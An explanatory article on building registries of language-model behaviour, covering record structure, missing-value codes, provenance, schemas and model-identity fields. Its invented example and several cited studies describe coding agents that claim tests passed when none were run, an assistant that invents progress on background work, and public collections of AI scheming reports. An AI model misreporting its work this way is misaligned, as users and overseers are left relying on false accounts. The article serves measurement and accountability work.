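# Behaviour registries for language models: how to record, compare and combine observations

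## What a behaviour registry records

A behaviour registry is a structured collection of records of what language models did, kept so that people can compare models and track their behaviour over time. A language model produces text in reply to text, but many products now also let it act, by editing files or running commands, and it is then usually called an agent. Test results, session logs and users' complaints already contain a lot of information about how models and agents behave, but in different formats and for different purposes. A registry puts that information into a form that people who did not observe the behaviour can use.

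In an invented case, a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a function that misreads dates and then run the project's tests. The agent reads three files, edits one, and reports that it has fixed the bug and that all tests pass. Its log, which lists each command it issued and the result, contains no command that runs a test. The programmer finds out the next morning, when a colleague runs the tests and two fail.

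The programmer might post a screenshot of the message with the comment "it lied about the tests". To compare the case with cases from other models, a stranger who found the post a year later would need to know which model and product were involved, whether the programmer had asked for a test run or only expected one, and whether the software for running the tests was installed on the machine. They would also need to know how often the same agent had truthfully reported passing tests that month. Most of these details are hard to recover unless somebody wrote them down at the time.

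Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, tested fourteen combinations of model and coding product on six small programming scenarios, three times each, and compared every final message with the agent's own command log. Parikh counted three behaviours together: claiming that tests passed without having run any, running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files but reporting almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. The combined count does not give the number of false test claims, but Parikh also published the transcripts, so readers can count those claims separately.

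### The basic terms

An *observation* is a record of what one system did on one occasion, without a judgement of motive, severity or type. In the invented case it might read: "The final message stated that all tests passed. The log contains no command that runs tests." An *assessment* is a separate, signed and dated judgement about an observation. The label "false claim of completion" and a severity score are both assessments. The programmer's word "lied" is also an assessment because it attributes an intention to the agent, and two careful people who accept the same observation can disagree about it.

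*Evidence* is the stored material behind an observation, here the final message and the session log. The screenshot is also evidence, but it is weak because it contains the claim and nothing to check it against. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in pull requests, the sets of proposed changes that programmers and agents submit to a software project. A pull request contains the finished work, but only the log shows whether the agent ran the tests and what it did when they failed.

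Several organisations may be involved in producing one reply. The *developer* trained the model, and the *provider* served it for the observed reply. If the programmer's requests went to a cloud company that runs the model under licence, that company is the provider. The *surface* is the way the user reached the model. In this case it is a third firm's coding agent, running inside an editor, but it could have been a chat app or an API, the programming interface through which other software sends requests to a model.

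The model, provider, surface and settings together make up the *configuration* that produced the behaviour. Parikh had a simulated user insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies inside Gemini CLI, and in all six inside OpenCode, another coding product. With so few replies, the difference could be due to chance. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides stronger evidence from 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. When Hagar added a stored note that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Because a setting like this note can change behaviour, a record that names only the model leaves out part of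 the cause.

The *task* is what somebody asked the system to do, or set it up to do, including the task's version and conditions. In this example, the task was to repair a function and run the tests, with the code in a particular state and the test software installed. The *outcome* is the recorded result of one attempt at the task. The agent's attempt ended in a finished edit and two failing tests. If the session had crashed halfway, the outcome would have been an error, and the attempt would still belong in the registry. The outcome is distinct from the behaviour of interest. The agent's claim to have seen the tests pass would have been just as unfounded if the colleague's tests had all passed the next morning.

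An *opportunity* is an occasion on which the behaviour could have occurred, whether or not it did. The number of opportunities is the denominator of the behaviour's rate. If the agent finished 400 comparable tasks in a month and made an unfounded claim about tests in six of them, the rate is 6/400, or 1.5%. Without the total of 400, a reader couldn't tell whether the behaviour was common or rare.

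A published percentage can be mistaken for the rate at which a behaviour occurs. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns, which are episodes where a user visibly pushed back against the agent. In 22.58% of these breakdowns, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that tests had succeeded. This percentage is a share of breakdowns, not the chance that an agent misreports in a given session. Over the study period, breakdowns became rarer per user message while the share involving misreporting grew, so these two trends alone do not show whether misreporting became more or less common.

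### How a registry differs from its neighbours

A leaderboard is a table of scores, such as the proportion of bugs that each agent repaired. An agent that invents test results could have the same score as one that never does. Scores also need context that leaderboards often lack. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model with published results of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test, a gap caused by different testing software. Readers also can't use a table of scores to find behaviours that the original testers did not think to score. *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay by the research organisation Transluce, argues for open behaviour data because it lets readers notice such behaviours.

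An evaluation log, by contrast, preserves one run in full. TRACE, the software that Hagar built for experiments on agents, saves the instructions, the complete text that the model received before each call, every use of a tool and every change to a file. It also saves the model name that the researcher requested and the name that was returned. Such a log would be about the best evidence possible for the invented case. A registry would link to the log and add a common description, so that someone could find similar runs of other models.

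Incident databases collect harmful events. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public example, covers "harms or near harms". Its newest entries in September 2026 included one about a medical transcription tool that reportedly added a false claim of drug use to a patient's record, and one about a police officer who reportedly tracked a woman through a licence-plate reader system. The database therefore covers what people do with AI systems as well as what the systems do. The invented case would probably not qualify, since a colleague caught the problem and nobody was harmed. A behaviour registry would include it, and ideally also the 394 sessions in which the agent made no such claim.

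A catalogue of deployed models lists the models available, who provides them, when they became available and on what terms. Registry maintainers need it to record each model's developer and provider correctly, but it does not describe how the models behave.

### Where records come from and what they can show

Records come from planned test runs, monitoring of real use, and reports by users or in published documents. A record's source limits what people can learn from it. The record may show only that a behaviour exists, or it may also show how often the behaviour occurs or whether it is becoming more or less common.

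In a planned test, somebody fixes the task in advance and runs it on chosen configurations. A single run can prove that a behaviour exists, and repeated runs give a rate for that task. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) is a current collection of this sort, assembled at Transluce. It contains over 175,000 annotated transcripts from six models, sorted into more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, some of which involve a model misrepresenting its own actions. Automated tools searched for prompts that set off a given behaviour, and another model judged the replies against a list of yes-or-no questions. The team then sampled many fresh replies to estimate how often each behaviour recurs. Some appear in 1% of replies, others nearly every time. Because the search selected prompts that set off the behaviour, these rates do not measure how often an ordinary user would meet it.

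Planned tests can also track change if someone repeats them unaltered on each new release. Parikh designed the scenarios for this purpose, and the coding tests cost about two dollars per configuration. Keeping the cost this low means doing few runs. If runs are independent, an agent that misbehaves 15% of the time will, about once in twenty tries, get through eighteen runs without misbehaving. Parikh also warns that providers alter models without notice, so the same name may cover a different system next month, and that a published test can end up in training data. An apparent improvement may then mean only that the model was trained on the test.

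Monitoring examines sessions that would have happened anyway. Its great advantage is that it can find behaviours nobody thought of beforehand. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI has models read stored ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened and look for something the assistant did to cause it. In one case, the assistant promised to work in the background, gave delivery times, and invented progress while the user waited for hours. Because the method depends on the user's reaction, it can miss problems the user never notices, such as tests that did not run.

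A collection that keeps every session, good or bad, also records the opportunities for a behaviour to occur. AgentLogs comes close to this for GitHub, a site where many programmers store and share code. It contains 635,886 coding-agent sessions from 40,565 public projects, collected regardless of outcome. A researcher could find the sessions that end with a claim that tests passed, check each log for a test command, and calculate how often the claim is unfounded. The result would apply to GitHub's own Copilot agent on public projects, because nearly all the sessions come from that agent.

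Selective collection can change the result a good deal. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had chosen to install a logging tool. The sessions scored an average of 73.2 out of 100 for success. The researchers calculate that this average would drop to 65.9 if users had abandoned a further 10% of sessions that the tool never captured, and each deserved a zero.

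Trends in monitored data need the same suspicion. In AgentLogs, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions from 24 November to 8 December 2025 are requests for code review, a type that hardly appears at any other time. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. An agent that only reviews code has fewer chances to claim that its own fix passed the tests, so the rate of false claims per session could have fallen in those two weeks even if no model changed. Use also fell, from about 3,000 sessions a day in early April 2026 to about 840 by September, so a raw count of false claims would probably have fallen too.

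Reports come from people who noticed something and made it public. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Loss of Control Observatory collects them from transcripts that users post on X. The evaluation organisation METR took more than half of the 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from developers' own publications. One well-documented report is enough to establish that a behaviour exists outside the laboratory, but reports don't show how often it occurs, because nobody posts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A case is also counted only after somebody has noticed it, thought it significant and posted it, as Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains. The observatory's count nearly doubled from June to July 2026, which may be because agents got worse, more people were using them, or the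 subject was in the news.

### How much to ask of contributors

The points so far all favour long records, but the programmer with the failing tests has perhaps five minutes to spare. A form that requires the provider, product version, settings and state of the code will often go unfinished. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing forms for reporting AI flaws have between 7 and 53 fields. It notes that more detail lets the recipient act faster but makes people less likely to submit a report at all.

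When a registry requires few fields, the gaps cause problems for people who use its records later. Every Eval Ever, a shared store of test results, requires few fields and so accepts results that a stricter scheme would reject, but in 98% of its rows the platform that served the model is unknown or missing. Tang and colleagues could not compare models, partly because the larger of their two sources did not record which model had run. Automatic capture helps only where the platform exposes the right field. In AgentLogs, 99.9% of sessions include the event that started them, but 25.3% lack the name of the model.

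The fields most worth requiring are therefore the ones that nobody can reconstruct later. In the invented case, these are the date, the surface and the log itself. A curator may be able to work out the task, the commands and perhaps the model from the log without asking the programmer again, but could work out none of these from an undated screenshot.

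## Laying out the records: tables, links and versions

A registry can collect all the right fields and still lose information through how it stores them. The simplest layout is a spreadsheet with one row per result and columns for the model, the task and the score. For the invented case, the row might read "model A, repair date function, 0", since two tests failed. An agent that had openly said it ran no tests would get the same row.

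Adding a column for the behaviour works only if each session has one reviewer, because each cell holds one label. If one reviewer calls a session a false claim of completion and another calls it a careless summary, the curator has to overwrite a judgement or copy the row. Copying can distort the rates, because a registry would probably order second readings only for suspicious sessions. If the six sessions with false claims get two rows each and the other 394 get one, counting rows gives 12/406, or 3.0%, when the true rate is 6/400, or 1.5%.

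Flat rows are still popular because they are easy to display. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, shows scores on each model's page. According to EvalEval's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, a guide from the research coalition behind Every Eval Ever, a score there needs only a dataset, a task and a value. In the guide's example, a free-text note reading "8-shot CoT" is the only sign that the model saw eight worked examples and reasoned step by step. The coalition's copying tool compares scores by dataset and task, so it flags a second, different score for the same model as a conflict, even if both are correct results from different set-ups. The row works well as a summary because it can link back to a full record, but it is a poor choice for the only copy.

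### Seven linked tables

Database designers give each kind of thing its own table. Every row has a key, an identifier unique within that table, and other tables refer to the row by its key.

| Table | Key | What one row holds | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | configuration ID | a model, provider, surface and settings | has many attempts |
| Task | task ID and version | an instruction and its conditions | has many attempts |
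| Attempt | attempt ID | one try at a task, with date and outcome | has many observations and many pieces of evidence |
| Observation | observation ID | a description of one thing the system did | has many assessments; cites one or more pieces of evidence |
| Evidence | evidence ID | one stored file, such as a log | can support many observations |
| Assessment | assessment ID | one judgement, signed and dated | belongs to one observation |
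| Incident | incident ID | one event | covers one or more observations |

Thousands of sessions can share a configuration, so the curator describes it once. The task's key includes its version because the same instruction, given for a different state of the code, is a different test. Every attempt gets a row, including the 394 in which the agent made no false claim, so the number of rows in this table is the denominator of a rate. The two reviewers who disagree each add an assessment, but the number of attempts stays at 400. If the programmer's post and the colleague's complaint describe the same morning, they are two reports of one incident.

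In JSON, a common text format for structured data, the invented case could look like this:

```json
{
  "configuration": {
    "id": "cfg-31", "model": "model-a",
    "model_version": {"missing": "unknown"},
    "provider": "cloud-b", "surface": "editor-agent-c",
    "temperature": {"missing": "withheld"}
  },
  "task": {
    "id": "task-12", "version": 1,
    "text": "Repair the date function, then run the tests"
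  },
  "attempt": {
    "id": "att-904", "configuration": "cfg-31",
    "task": "task-12", "task_version": 1,
    "date": "2026-09-14",
    "outcome": {"status": "finished", "tests_failed": 2}
  },
  "observation": {
    "id": "obs-2210", "attempt": "att-904",
    "evidence": ["ev-1", "ev-2"],
    "text": "The final message stated that all tests passed. The log contains no command that runs tests."
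  },
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "ev-1", "attempt": "att-904", "kind": "final_message", "sha256": "9c1e..."},
    {"id": "ev-2", "attempt": "att-904", "kind": "command_log", "sha256": "41b7..."}
  ],
  "assessments": [
    {"id": "as-1", "observation": "obs-2210", "by": "reviewer-4",
     "date": "2026-09-16", "label": "false_claim_of_completion"},
    {"id": "as-2", "observation": "obs-2210", "by": "reviewer-9",
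     "date": "2026-09-20", "label": "careless_summary"}
  ],
  "incident": {"id": "inc-58", "observations": ["obs-2210"]}
}
```

Links mostly run from the newer record to the older one. Each assessment links to its observation, and each observation links to its attempt, so a reviewer can add a judgement years later without editing existing records. Similarly, a curator who later finds a second affected session publishes a new version of the incident with a longer list of sessions.

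If an attempt has no observations, readers can't tell whether a reviewer found nothing in the log or nobody read it. An agent could then appear better behaved than the others only because nobody has read its logs. A registry that publishes rates should therefore store negative findings as observations too, such as "The final message makes no claim about tests."

### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues faced many of these problems when they built Every Eval Ever, which stores about 230,000 test results taken from 31 formats. Its schema, the formal description of what a record may contain, covers runs and scores. It has nothing like an observation or an incident, so a behaviour registry can borrow only part of it. Each record is a JSON file about one run of one model, with information in five blocks:

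- The source metadata identify who produced the result, whether they ran the test or copied the number from a paper or leaderboard, and how they are connected to the model's developer.
- The model information gives the developer and model name, along with the online platform or local software that ran the model.
- The configuration holds settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's replies vary.
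- The results contain one entry per measure, and each entry states whether a low score is good. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language and poor on a measure of working code.
- The instance data, which are optional, hold the individual questions and replies in a separate file.

A run can cover hundreds of questions, so an attempt in a registry corresponds to one question and its reply in the instance data.

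Contributors must fill in only seven top-level fields: the schema version, the run's identifier, the record's creation time, the source, the testing software, the model and the results. This allows them to add results copied from papers, but only 23% of rows, averaged over the 31 formats, give the temperature. The treatment of dates is the most questionable part for a behaviour registry, because the date of the run, unlike the record's creation date, is optional. That makes sense for scores copied from old papers, but somebody following a behaviour over time needs to know when each run took place.

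A program checks each submission for required fields, data types and permitted values, but it cannot check whether the values are true or even informative. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the schema from July 2026, includes a proposal to show contributors an explicit fallback for the testing software, with "unknown" as both its name and its version. A record filled in that way passes the check. According to the same review, people without standard testing software had entered "a lot of different things" in the name field. Free text like this is easy to collect but very hard to query. In the published counts, "Google" and "Gemini" appear as two separate platforms. A short list of permitted values with an "other" option would prevent most of this, but somebody would have to maintain the list.

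#### The extension slot

The schema rejects unfamiliar fields at the top level of a record, so anything it does not cover goes into free-form slots called *additional_details*. Drupal, an open-source project that makes software for building websites, has used these slots. According to Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking*, its developers had planned a separate block for Drupal-specific information but dropped the idea because the schema would reject it.

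The free slot lets a project adopt the schema without waiting for a committee. But one contributor might write *tests_run: false* in it and another *ran_test_suite: "no"*, and a search for either would miss the other. Misspellings can also go unnoticed. In Drupal's own test files, a developer could type *expecteed_facts* for *expected_facts* and get a low score or a skipped row with no clear warning. A schema that rejects unfamiliar fields catches such mistakes, except inside a free slot. Fields that several contributors keep adding to the slot are good candidates for the next version of the schema.

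#### A random identifier for every run

Every Eval Ever names each result file with a random identifier, a UUID. Batzner and colleagues decided against a fingerprint, an identifier computed from the model, test and settings, because no fixed list of settings can reliably identify a run. Two runs may look identical only because neither contributor recorded the setting that differed.

A fingerprint would also merge genuine repeats, such as Parikh's three runs of each coding scenario. Tidyverse, which maintains software for the statistical language R, chose a compromise for its evaluation package vitals. Since May 2026, the package's task identifiers have combined the task name, the model name and a code computed from the other arguments, so the log viewer no longer shows runs with different models or arguments as retries of a single run. This still relies on everyone spelling the model's name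 the same way.

Contributors to Every Eval Ever often spell model names inconsistently. Its list of the most frequently tested models has "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" in seventh place with 610 runs and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in eighth with 604. If both spellings mean the same model, it has 1,214 runs and belongs in second place, three runs ahead of GPT-4. A fingerprint that included the name would treat the two spellings as two models. A random identifier stays the same when someone later corrects the spelling. But the schema also has a second, readable identifier, made from the test's name, the model's name and the record's creation time. The instance file refers to its parent by this second identifier, so correcting the model's name in only one of the two files can break the link.

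With random identifiers, duplicates stay in the collection. Suppose the programmer in the invented case uploads the session, and the employer's logging tool uploads it too. The registry now has 401 attempts and seven false claims, and the rate rises from 1.5% to 1.7% although there was no new attempt. Every Eval Ever's checker warns about records with the same model, test, measure and evaluator, which are likely duplicates, but accepts them, so the analyst has to decide which ones to merge. The team plans to publish standard rules for this. EvalEval's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* says that another project already standardises and joins the raw rows for the coalition's own website.

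It is reasonable to let analysts decide which records count as duplicates, since comparing providers and counting test runs require different rules. But two careful people can then download the same data and publish different totals. A registry can make duplicates easier to find by keeping the random identifier as the key and storing codes computed from each record's contents as ordinary fields. Two attempts with identical log files are almost certainly the same attempt, but if one uploader removed a password from the log first, the files differ and somebody has to compare them by eye.

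Random identifiers work only if they really are random. The July review mentions a fault, since closed, in which two tests, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, received the same file name. Random identifiers would practically never collide like this, so a program had presumably computed the names from too little information.

#### Instance data in a companion file

The individual questions and replies are stored in a second, larger file with one line per question. Readers can get the scores from the main record alone and open the second file if they doubt a score. The main record stores the second file's location, number of lines and checksum (a code computed from its contents), so readers can tell if the file has been cut short or changed.

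Because the companion file is optional, many records contain a score and nothing to examine it with. Where the file exists, a reply that contributes to two measures should have two lines under the schema, so analysts have to count distinct attempts rather than lines to avoid the same problem as in the spreadsheet with copied rows. One user complained in the review that the main file gives an overall average, such as a "mean win rate", the same structure as the individual results it summarises, so software has no reliable way to distinguish them.

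### OpenEval

Every Eval Ever organizes its records by run, while OpenEval organizes them by test item, such as a single question, and stores every model's response under that item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval as a demonstration that sharing item-level data is feasible. The repository holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each response belongs to one item, comes from one model, and can have several scores.

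This arrangement makes faulty questions easy to find, because all the responses to an item are in one place. If strong models fail an item that weak ones pass, the reference answer may be wrong. In Every Eval Ever, the same comparison requires matching lines from many files. Item numbers differ between sources, so the schema offers an optional code, computed from the question and the reference answer, to match them.

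OpenEval also stores the original item separately from the text the model received, and a behaviour registry should too. In the invented case, the programmer typed one sentence, but the coding product probably surrounded it with pages of its own instructions. An instruction such as "always end with a confident summary" could explain much of the model's behaviour.

OpenEval uses readable identifiers. Its published example joins the test's name, the time the item entered the repository, an item number, the model's name and a response number, so anyone can see which item a response belongs to. But if the maintainers later correct the model's name, they must either keep an identifier that is now wrong or change it and break every reference to it. An item loaded twice would also get two identifiers, because each includes the time of entry. The example gives no provider and no date for the model's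 reply, so readers could not tell from records like it whether a model's behaviour changed in September.

Organising records around the item works well for planned tests, where hundreds of models answer the same question. It works less well for other records. Nobody else will ever ask an agent to repair that date function in that state of the code, so the item would only ever have one response. If a registry keeps tasks and attempts in separate tables, users can search by task to get OpenEval's view or by configuration to get a view by model.

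### Storing what is missing

OpenEval requires contributors to fill in a test's name. They must also include the version field, but they may leave it blank. If the version is blank, later readers cannot tell whether the test has no versions or the contributor did not know which one it was.

A registry needs at least four separate values for missing information.

| Value | Meaning | Example from the invented case |
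|---|---|---|
| unknown | somebody tried to find out and failed | the exact model version, which the editor does not display |
| not applicable | the question has no answer for this attempt | the duration of the test run, since there was none |
| withheld | somebody has the value and has not released it | the temperature, which the product's maker keeps private |
| not recorded | nobody wrote it down | the computer's operating system |

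Different kinds of missing value call for different actions. A curator can email the programmer about the operating system, but asking about the model version again would waste everyone's time. A withheld value may become available later. For example, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests that maintainers could hold back test items for a fixed period and announce the release date in advance. An attempt marked "not applicable" is left out of the calculation. If somebody entered a duration of zero for the test run that never happened, the agent's tests would look faster than they are.

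It is safest to record the reason a value is missing separately from the value itself, as in the skeleton's *missing* entries. If a column of numbers uses a code such as -1 or 999 for missing values, someone will eventually include that code in an average by mistake.

Batzner and colleagues rightly say that a record should show when a setting is missing and never silently fill it in. Among the results that don't name a platform, contributors left the field out of 184,929 and wrote "unknown" in 42,260. These entries don't show whether the contributors who wrote "unknown" looked harder for the platform. The July review still lists as undecided whether "unknown" suits every kind of field, including numeric ones.

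Some of the project's converters, the programs that translate results from other formats, also depart from the principle. One records a score of 0.0 and marks the answer as incorrect when it finds no numerical score for a question. If a model answered 80 of 90 scored questions correctly and ten more questions had no score, its accuracy would be 88.9%, but recalculating it from the converted lines would give 80%. Another converter uses the date of import when it cannot find the date of the run, so a result from 2023 could appear as a 2026 result in an analysis of trends.

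Recording a behaviour as "no" by default is dangerous when observations are missing. Suppose the logs of 100 out of 400 sessions are lost, and the remaining 300 contain six false claims. If the database fills the gaps with "no false claim", the reported rate is 1.5%. The rate in the surviving logs is 2%, and the rate across all 400 sessions could be anywhere from 1.5% to 26.5%, depending on the lost ones. A competing model with a 2% rate would look worse, mainly because its logs are complete.

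### Tracing a record to its origin

Several people and programs may handle the material behind an observation before a reader sees it. In the invented case, the programmer exports the log, a curator removes a password, a program extracts the list of commands, and a reviewer writes the observation. If the program turns out to skip commands the agent ran in the background, someone must find every observation that relied on the program's output.

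PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), supplies a vocabulary for such chains. It is independent of any subject area and allows additions (W3C, 2012). Its three basic types are entities, activities and agents. Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains standards for describing documents, defines an entity as a thing with fixed aspects and an activity as something that happens over a period of time. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software with some responsibility for what happened. This meaning is wider than that of "coding agent", so a registry that uses both terms should distinguish them clearly.

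In these terms, the original log and the cleaned log are entities, removing the password is an activity, and the curator is the agent responsible for it. The cleaned log links to the original through *wasDerivedFrom*. The documentation of prov, a software library for working with the standard, lists three more specific kinds of derivation: revision, quotation and primary source. These are useful for public reports. For example, a registry may hold separate records for a screenshot, a post that shows it and a newspaper article that quotes the post. From the links, a reader can see that all three records rest on one screenshot and should count as one piece of evidence.

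Few contributors will write out a full PROV description. A registry gets most of the benefit from four fields on each derived file: what the file came from, what step produced it, who or what carried out the step, and when.

The *sha256* entries in the skeleton are hashes. A hash is a short code that a standard formula computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character of the file gives a different code. A reader who downloads the log can recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one. A match shows that the file is the same one the registry received, but not that it was genuine, because someone could have edited the log before uploading it. When the curator removes a password, the registry should store hashes of both versions, so that someone with access to the original can later confirm which file the public copy came from.

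### Corrections that leave the original in place

Hashes are of little use if maintainers can replace a file and its hash together without anyone noticing. Many archives are therefore append-only, which means that people can add records but not change or remove them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends this for companies that use language models. It describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which model version and instructions were active that day and who had approved them, but the information is scattered over configuration files and email threads. The paper proposes storing approvals and exceptions, with the reasons for them, in the same log as technical changes.

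A registry should also log its own decisions, especially changes of label. Suppose it reports in September that reviewers labelled 40 sessions as false claims. In October the maintainers narrow the definition, and 15 of those sessions lose the label. If the maintainers overwrite the old labels, nobody can reproduce the September figure, and the agent appears to have improved by more than a third. If assessments are dated, anyone can apply either definition to both months. Drupal's developers described a similar fault in their testing software. Raising a pass mark from 0.7 to 0.8 shifted the scores of every system under test, and nothing connected the shift to its cause. The example in Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* now gives the scoring rules a version number, and an assessment should include one too.

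Every Eval Ever also treats accepted records as permanent. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* compares the project's controls with Wikipedia's, since contributors cannot delete a record or quietly overwrite it. To fix a small error, such as a mistyped name, the contributor adds a corrected record, and the two records refer to each other. If a record was wrong from the start, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a brief reason. In both cases the original remains, so that earlier analyses still work.

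When people disagree about a valid result, the maintainers mark it as disputed without deciding who is right. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a developer who objects that a leaderboard tested its agent with outdated software. The old result would stay, with a link to the discussion, and the developer could submit a new one. No such dispute has arisen yet, so these procedures are still a proposal.

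Marking an old record as retracted changes its file, and therefore its hash. A registry can avoid this by publishing the retraction as a new record that points to the old one. Software may still show the old record without checking for a retraction, so the registry's own search page and downloads should apply retractions by default.

Append-only storage also needs an exception for material that nobody should have published. If the agent's log contains a customer's address, leaving it online for the sake of reproducibility would be wrong. The maintainers can delete the file but keep the evidence row, adding the date of the deletion, the reason and the name of the person who decided, so that later readers know the evidence existed and why it was removed.

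### Changing the schema without rewriting the past

Schemas change too, because models gain new abilities and maintainers notice things they left out. Every record in Every Eval Ever lists the schema version its contributor used and remains valid under that version. The project plans conversion tools where possible but does not overwrite old records, so analysts may have to read several versions at once.

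Maintainers can approve small additions to the schema themselves. A change that would break existing software requires a public proposal and open discussion, followed by a decision by consensus or, failing that, by majority. The change log records any objections. In July 2026 the schema was still at version 0.2.2, and the review listed 79 open comments and none resolved. A registry that adopts the schema now should store the version number with every record and expect to convert its data later.

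*Schema Reference*, the documentation of a smaller evaluation project, distinguishes harmless changes from disruptive ones. The project may add optional fields at any time, and older software ignores them. It publishes a new major version alongside the old one whenever it removes or renames a field, changes a field's type, shortens a list of permitted values or makes more fields compulsory. By this standard, some commenters on Every Eval Ever have requested disruptive changes. One such change would require contributors to state how the model was deployed, for instance through an API or on their own machines, and existing records have no field for this.

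If the registry in the invented case adds a field next year for whether the test software was installed, searches of that field should show "not recorded" for the September record. If the conversion program enters "no" instead, the agent will seem to have had an excuse.

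## Recording the model and its provider

The skeleton record has one field for the model and one for the provider. These are enough to label a chart, but they hold only what somebody typed or a program filled in. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) points out that a customer sends a model's name to a provider and gets text back, but nothing in the exchange proves that the named model wrote it. The same name can also refer to different weights (the model's learned numbers) at different times, and the same weights can behave differently on two companies' machines. A registry therefore needs several fields to identify a model.

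### The identity fields

The table shows these fields filled in for two versions of the invented case. In the first, the agent runs on a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private. In the second, it runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and serve.

| Field | Mistake it prevents | Closed model | Open-weight model on a third-party host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | crediting the model to a company that only served it | developer-a | developer-d |
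| Name requested | losing track of what the user or product asked for | model-a | model-d-27b |
| Name reported back | missing a switch to another version | unknown | model-d-27b-fp8 |
| Kind of name | treating a moving target as fixed | alias | snapshot |
| Provider | blaming the developer for a host's choices | cloud-b | host-e |
| Router | treating several hosts as one | not applicable | router-f |
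| Numerical precision | comparing a compressed copy with the original | withheld | 8-bit, developer's own file |
| Inference software and version | mistaking a serving fault for the model's behaviour | withheld | engine-g 2.4 |
| Reasoning setting | comparing a model that reasons first with one that does not | unknown | off |

The host's documentation supplies most of the values for the open-weight model, but for the closed model the curator can often only record why a value is missing.

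A *router* is a service that forwards each request to one of several hosts. The router needs its own field because hosts differ. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that served the same model through OpenRouter, a large router. In ten pairs, the two hosts' answers differed more than those of the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Readers cannot explain such differences from a record that names only the router.

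Numerical precision is the number of bits the provider uses to store each weight. Many providers use fewer bits than the developer did because this makes the model cheaper to run. This form of compression is called quantisation. Recording the number of bits is not enough on its own. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and found seven that solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. Four of the seven were compressed copies of one small coding model. Patodiya compressed the original weights again, at the same levels and with the same tools, but added a calibration step that uses sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most. At three of the four levels, the score rose from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks.

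An earlier version of that study grouped the files by distributor rather than by recipe, and wrongly reported the failing files as defective conversions. A registry can avoid this mistake by recording the conversion recipe, or at least a hash of the file, along with the precision.

Faults in inference software, the program that runs a model's weights, can look like the model's own faults to someone who sees only the scores. Batzner and colleagues repeated some published tests on their own machines and compared their replies with the official ones, one by one. On one reasoning test, the official replies from the Pythia models were empty and had scored zero, while the local replies contained text and scored slightly above zero.

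The reasoning setting controls whether and how much a model works through a problem in text before it answers. Providers do not always follow the request. In Bruckner's data, 0.76% of replies came with a reasoning trace even though the request had switched reasoning off, and these replies came from 14 combinations of model and provider. A registry should therefore store the requested setting and note any reasoning visible in the reply.

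### How often the provider is missing

The serving platform is unknown or absent in 98% of Every Eval Ever's rows and is recorded for only about 2,400 runs. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, the platform was recorded for 27% of rows on average.

The second figure looks better because a few huge sources no longer dominate it. One of them, alphaXiv, a site built around research papers, supplies 71% of the runs. At least 98% of its rows don't name a platform, even assuming that every row in the collection that does name one came from alphaXiv. Some smaller sources name the platform much more often, so it can be collected, but it is hard to recover from a score that somebody copied out of a paper.

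The rows that do name a platform mix software, routers and providers. The most common entry, with 849 runs, is Ollama, which is software. OpenRouter, a router, is listed alongside Anthropic and Together, which serve models themselves. With separate fields for provider, router and software, a contributor who knew only one of the three could still put it in the right place.

### Why the requested and reported names are separate

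An agent requests a model by name, and many APIs return a model name with the reply. Hagar's TRACE stores both names because the requested one may not refer to a stable model. Suppose the agent in the invented case requests "model-a" and the API returns the name "model-a-2026-08-20". The registry then has a record of which snapshot the alias pointed to that day. If the returned name changes in mid-September and false test claims become more common at the same time, the new snapshot is a likely cause. A registry that stored only the requested names would show one model getting worse, with no sign that the snapshot had changed. If it stored only the returned names, readers could not tell whether users had chosen a new model or the provider had moved the alias.

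OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data programs log about their own operation, makes the same distinction. Its conventions for generative AI define *gen_ai.request.model* for the model name in the request, *gen_ai.response.model* for the model name in the reply, and *gen_ai.provider.name* for the provider. A registry that keeps these fields separate can import such logs without anyone having to guess which of the two names a single "model" column holds.

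The reported name can add detail. One of Every Eval Ever's converters may change "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" to "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18" after reading the model name stored with individual replies. The new string includes the snapshot's date but omits Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, so the provider needs its own field.

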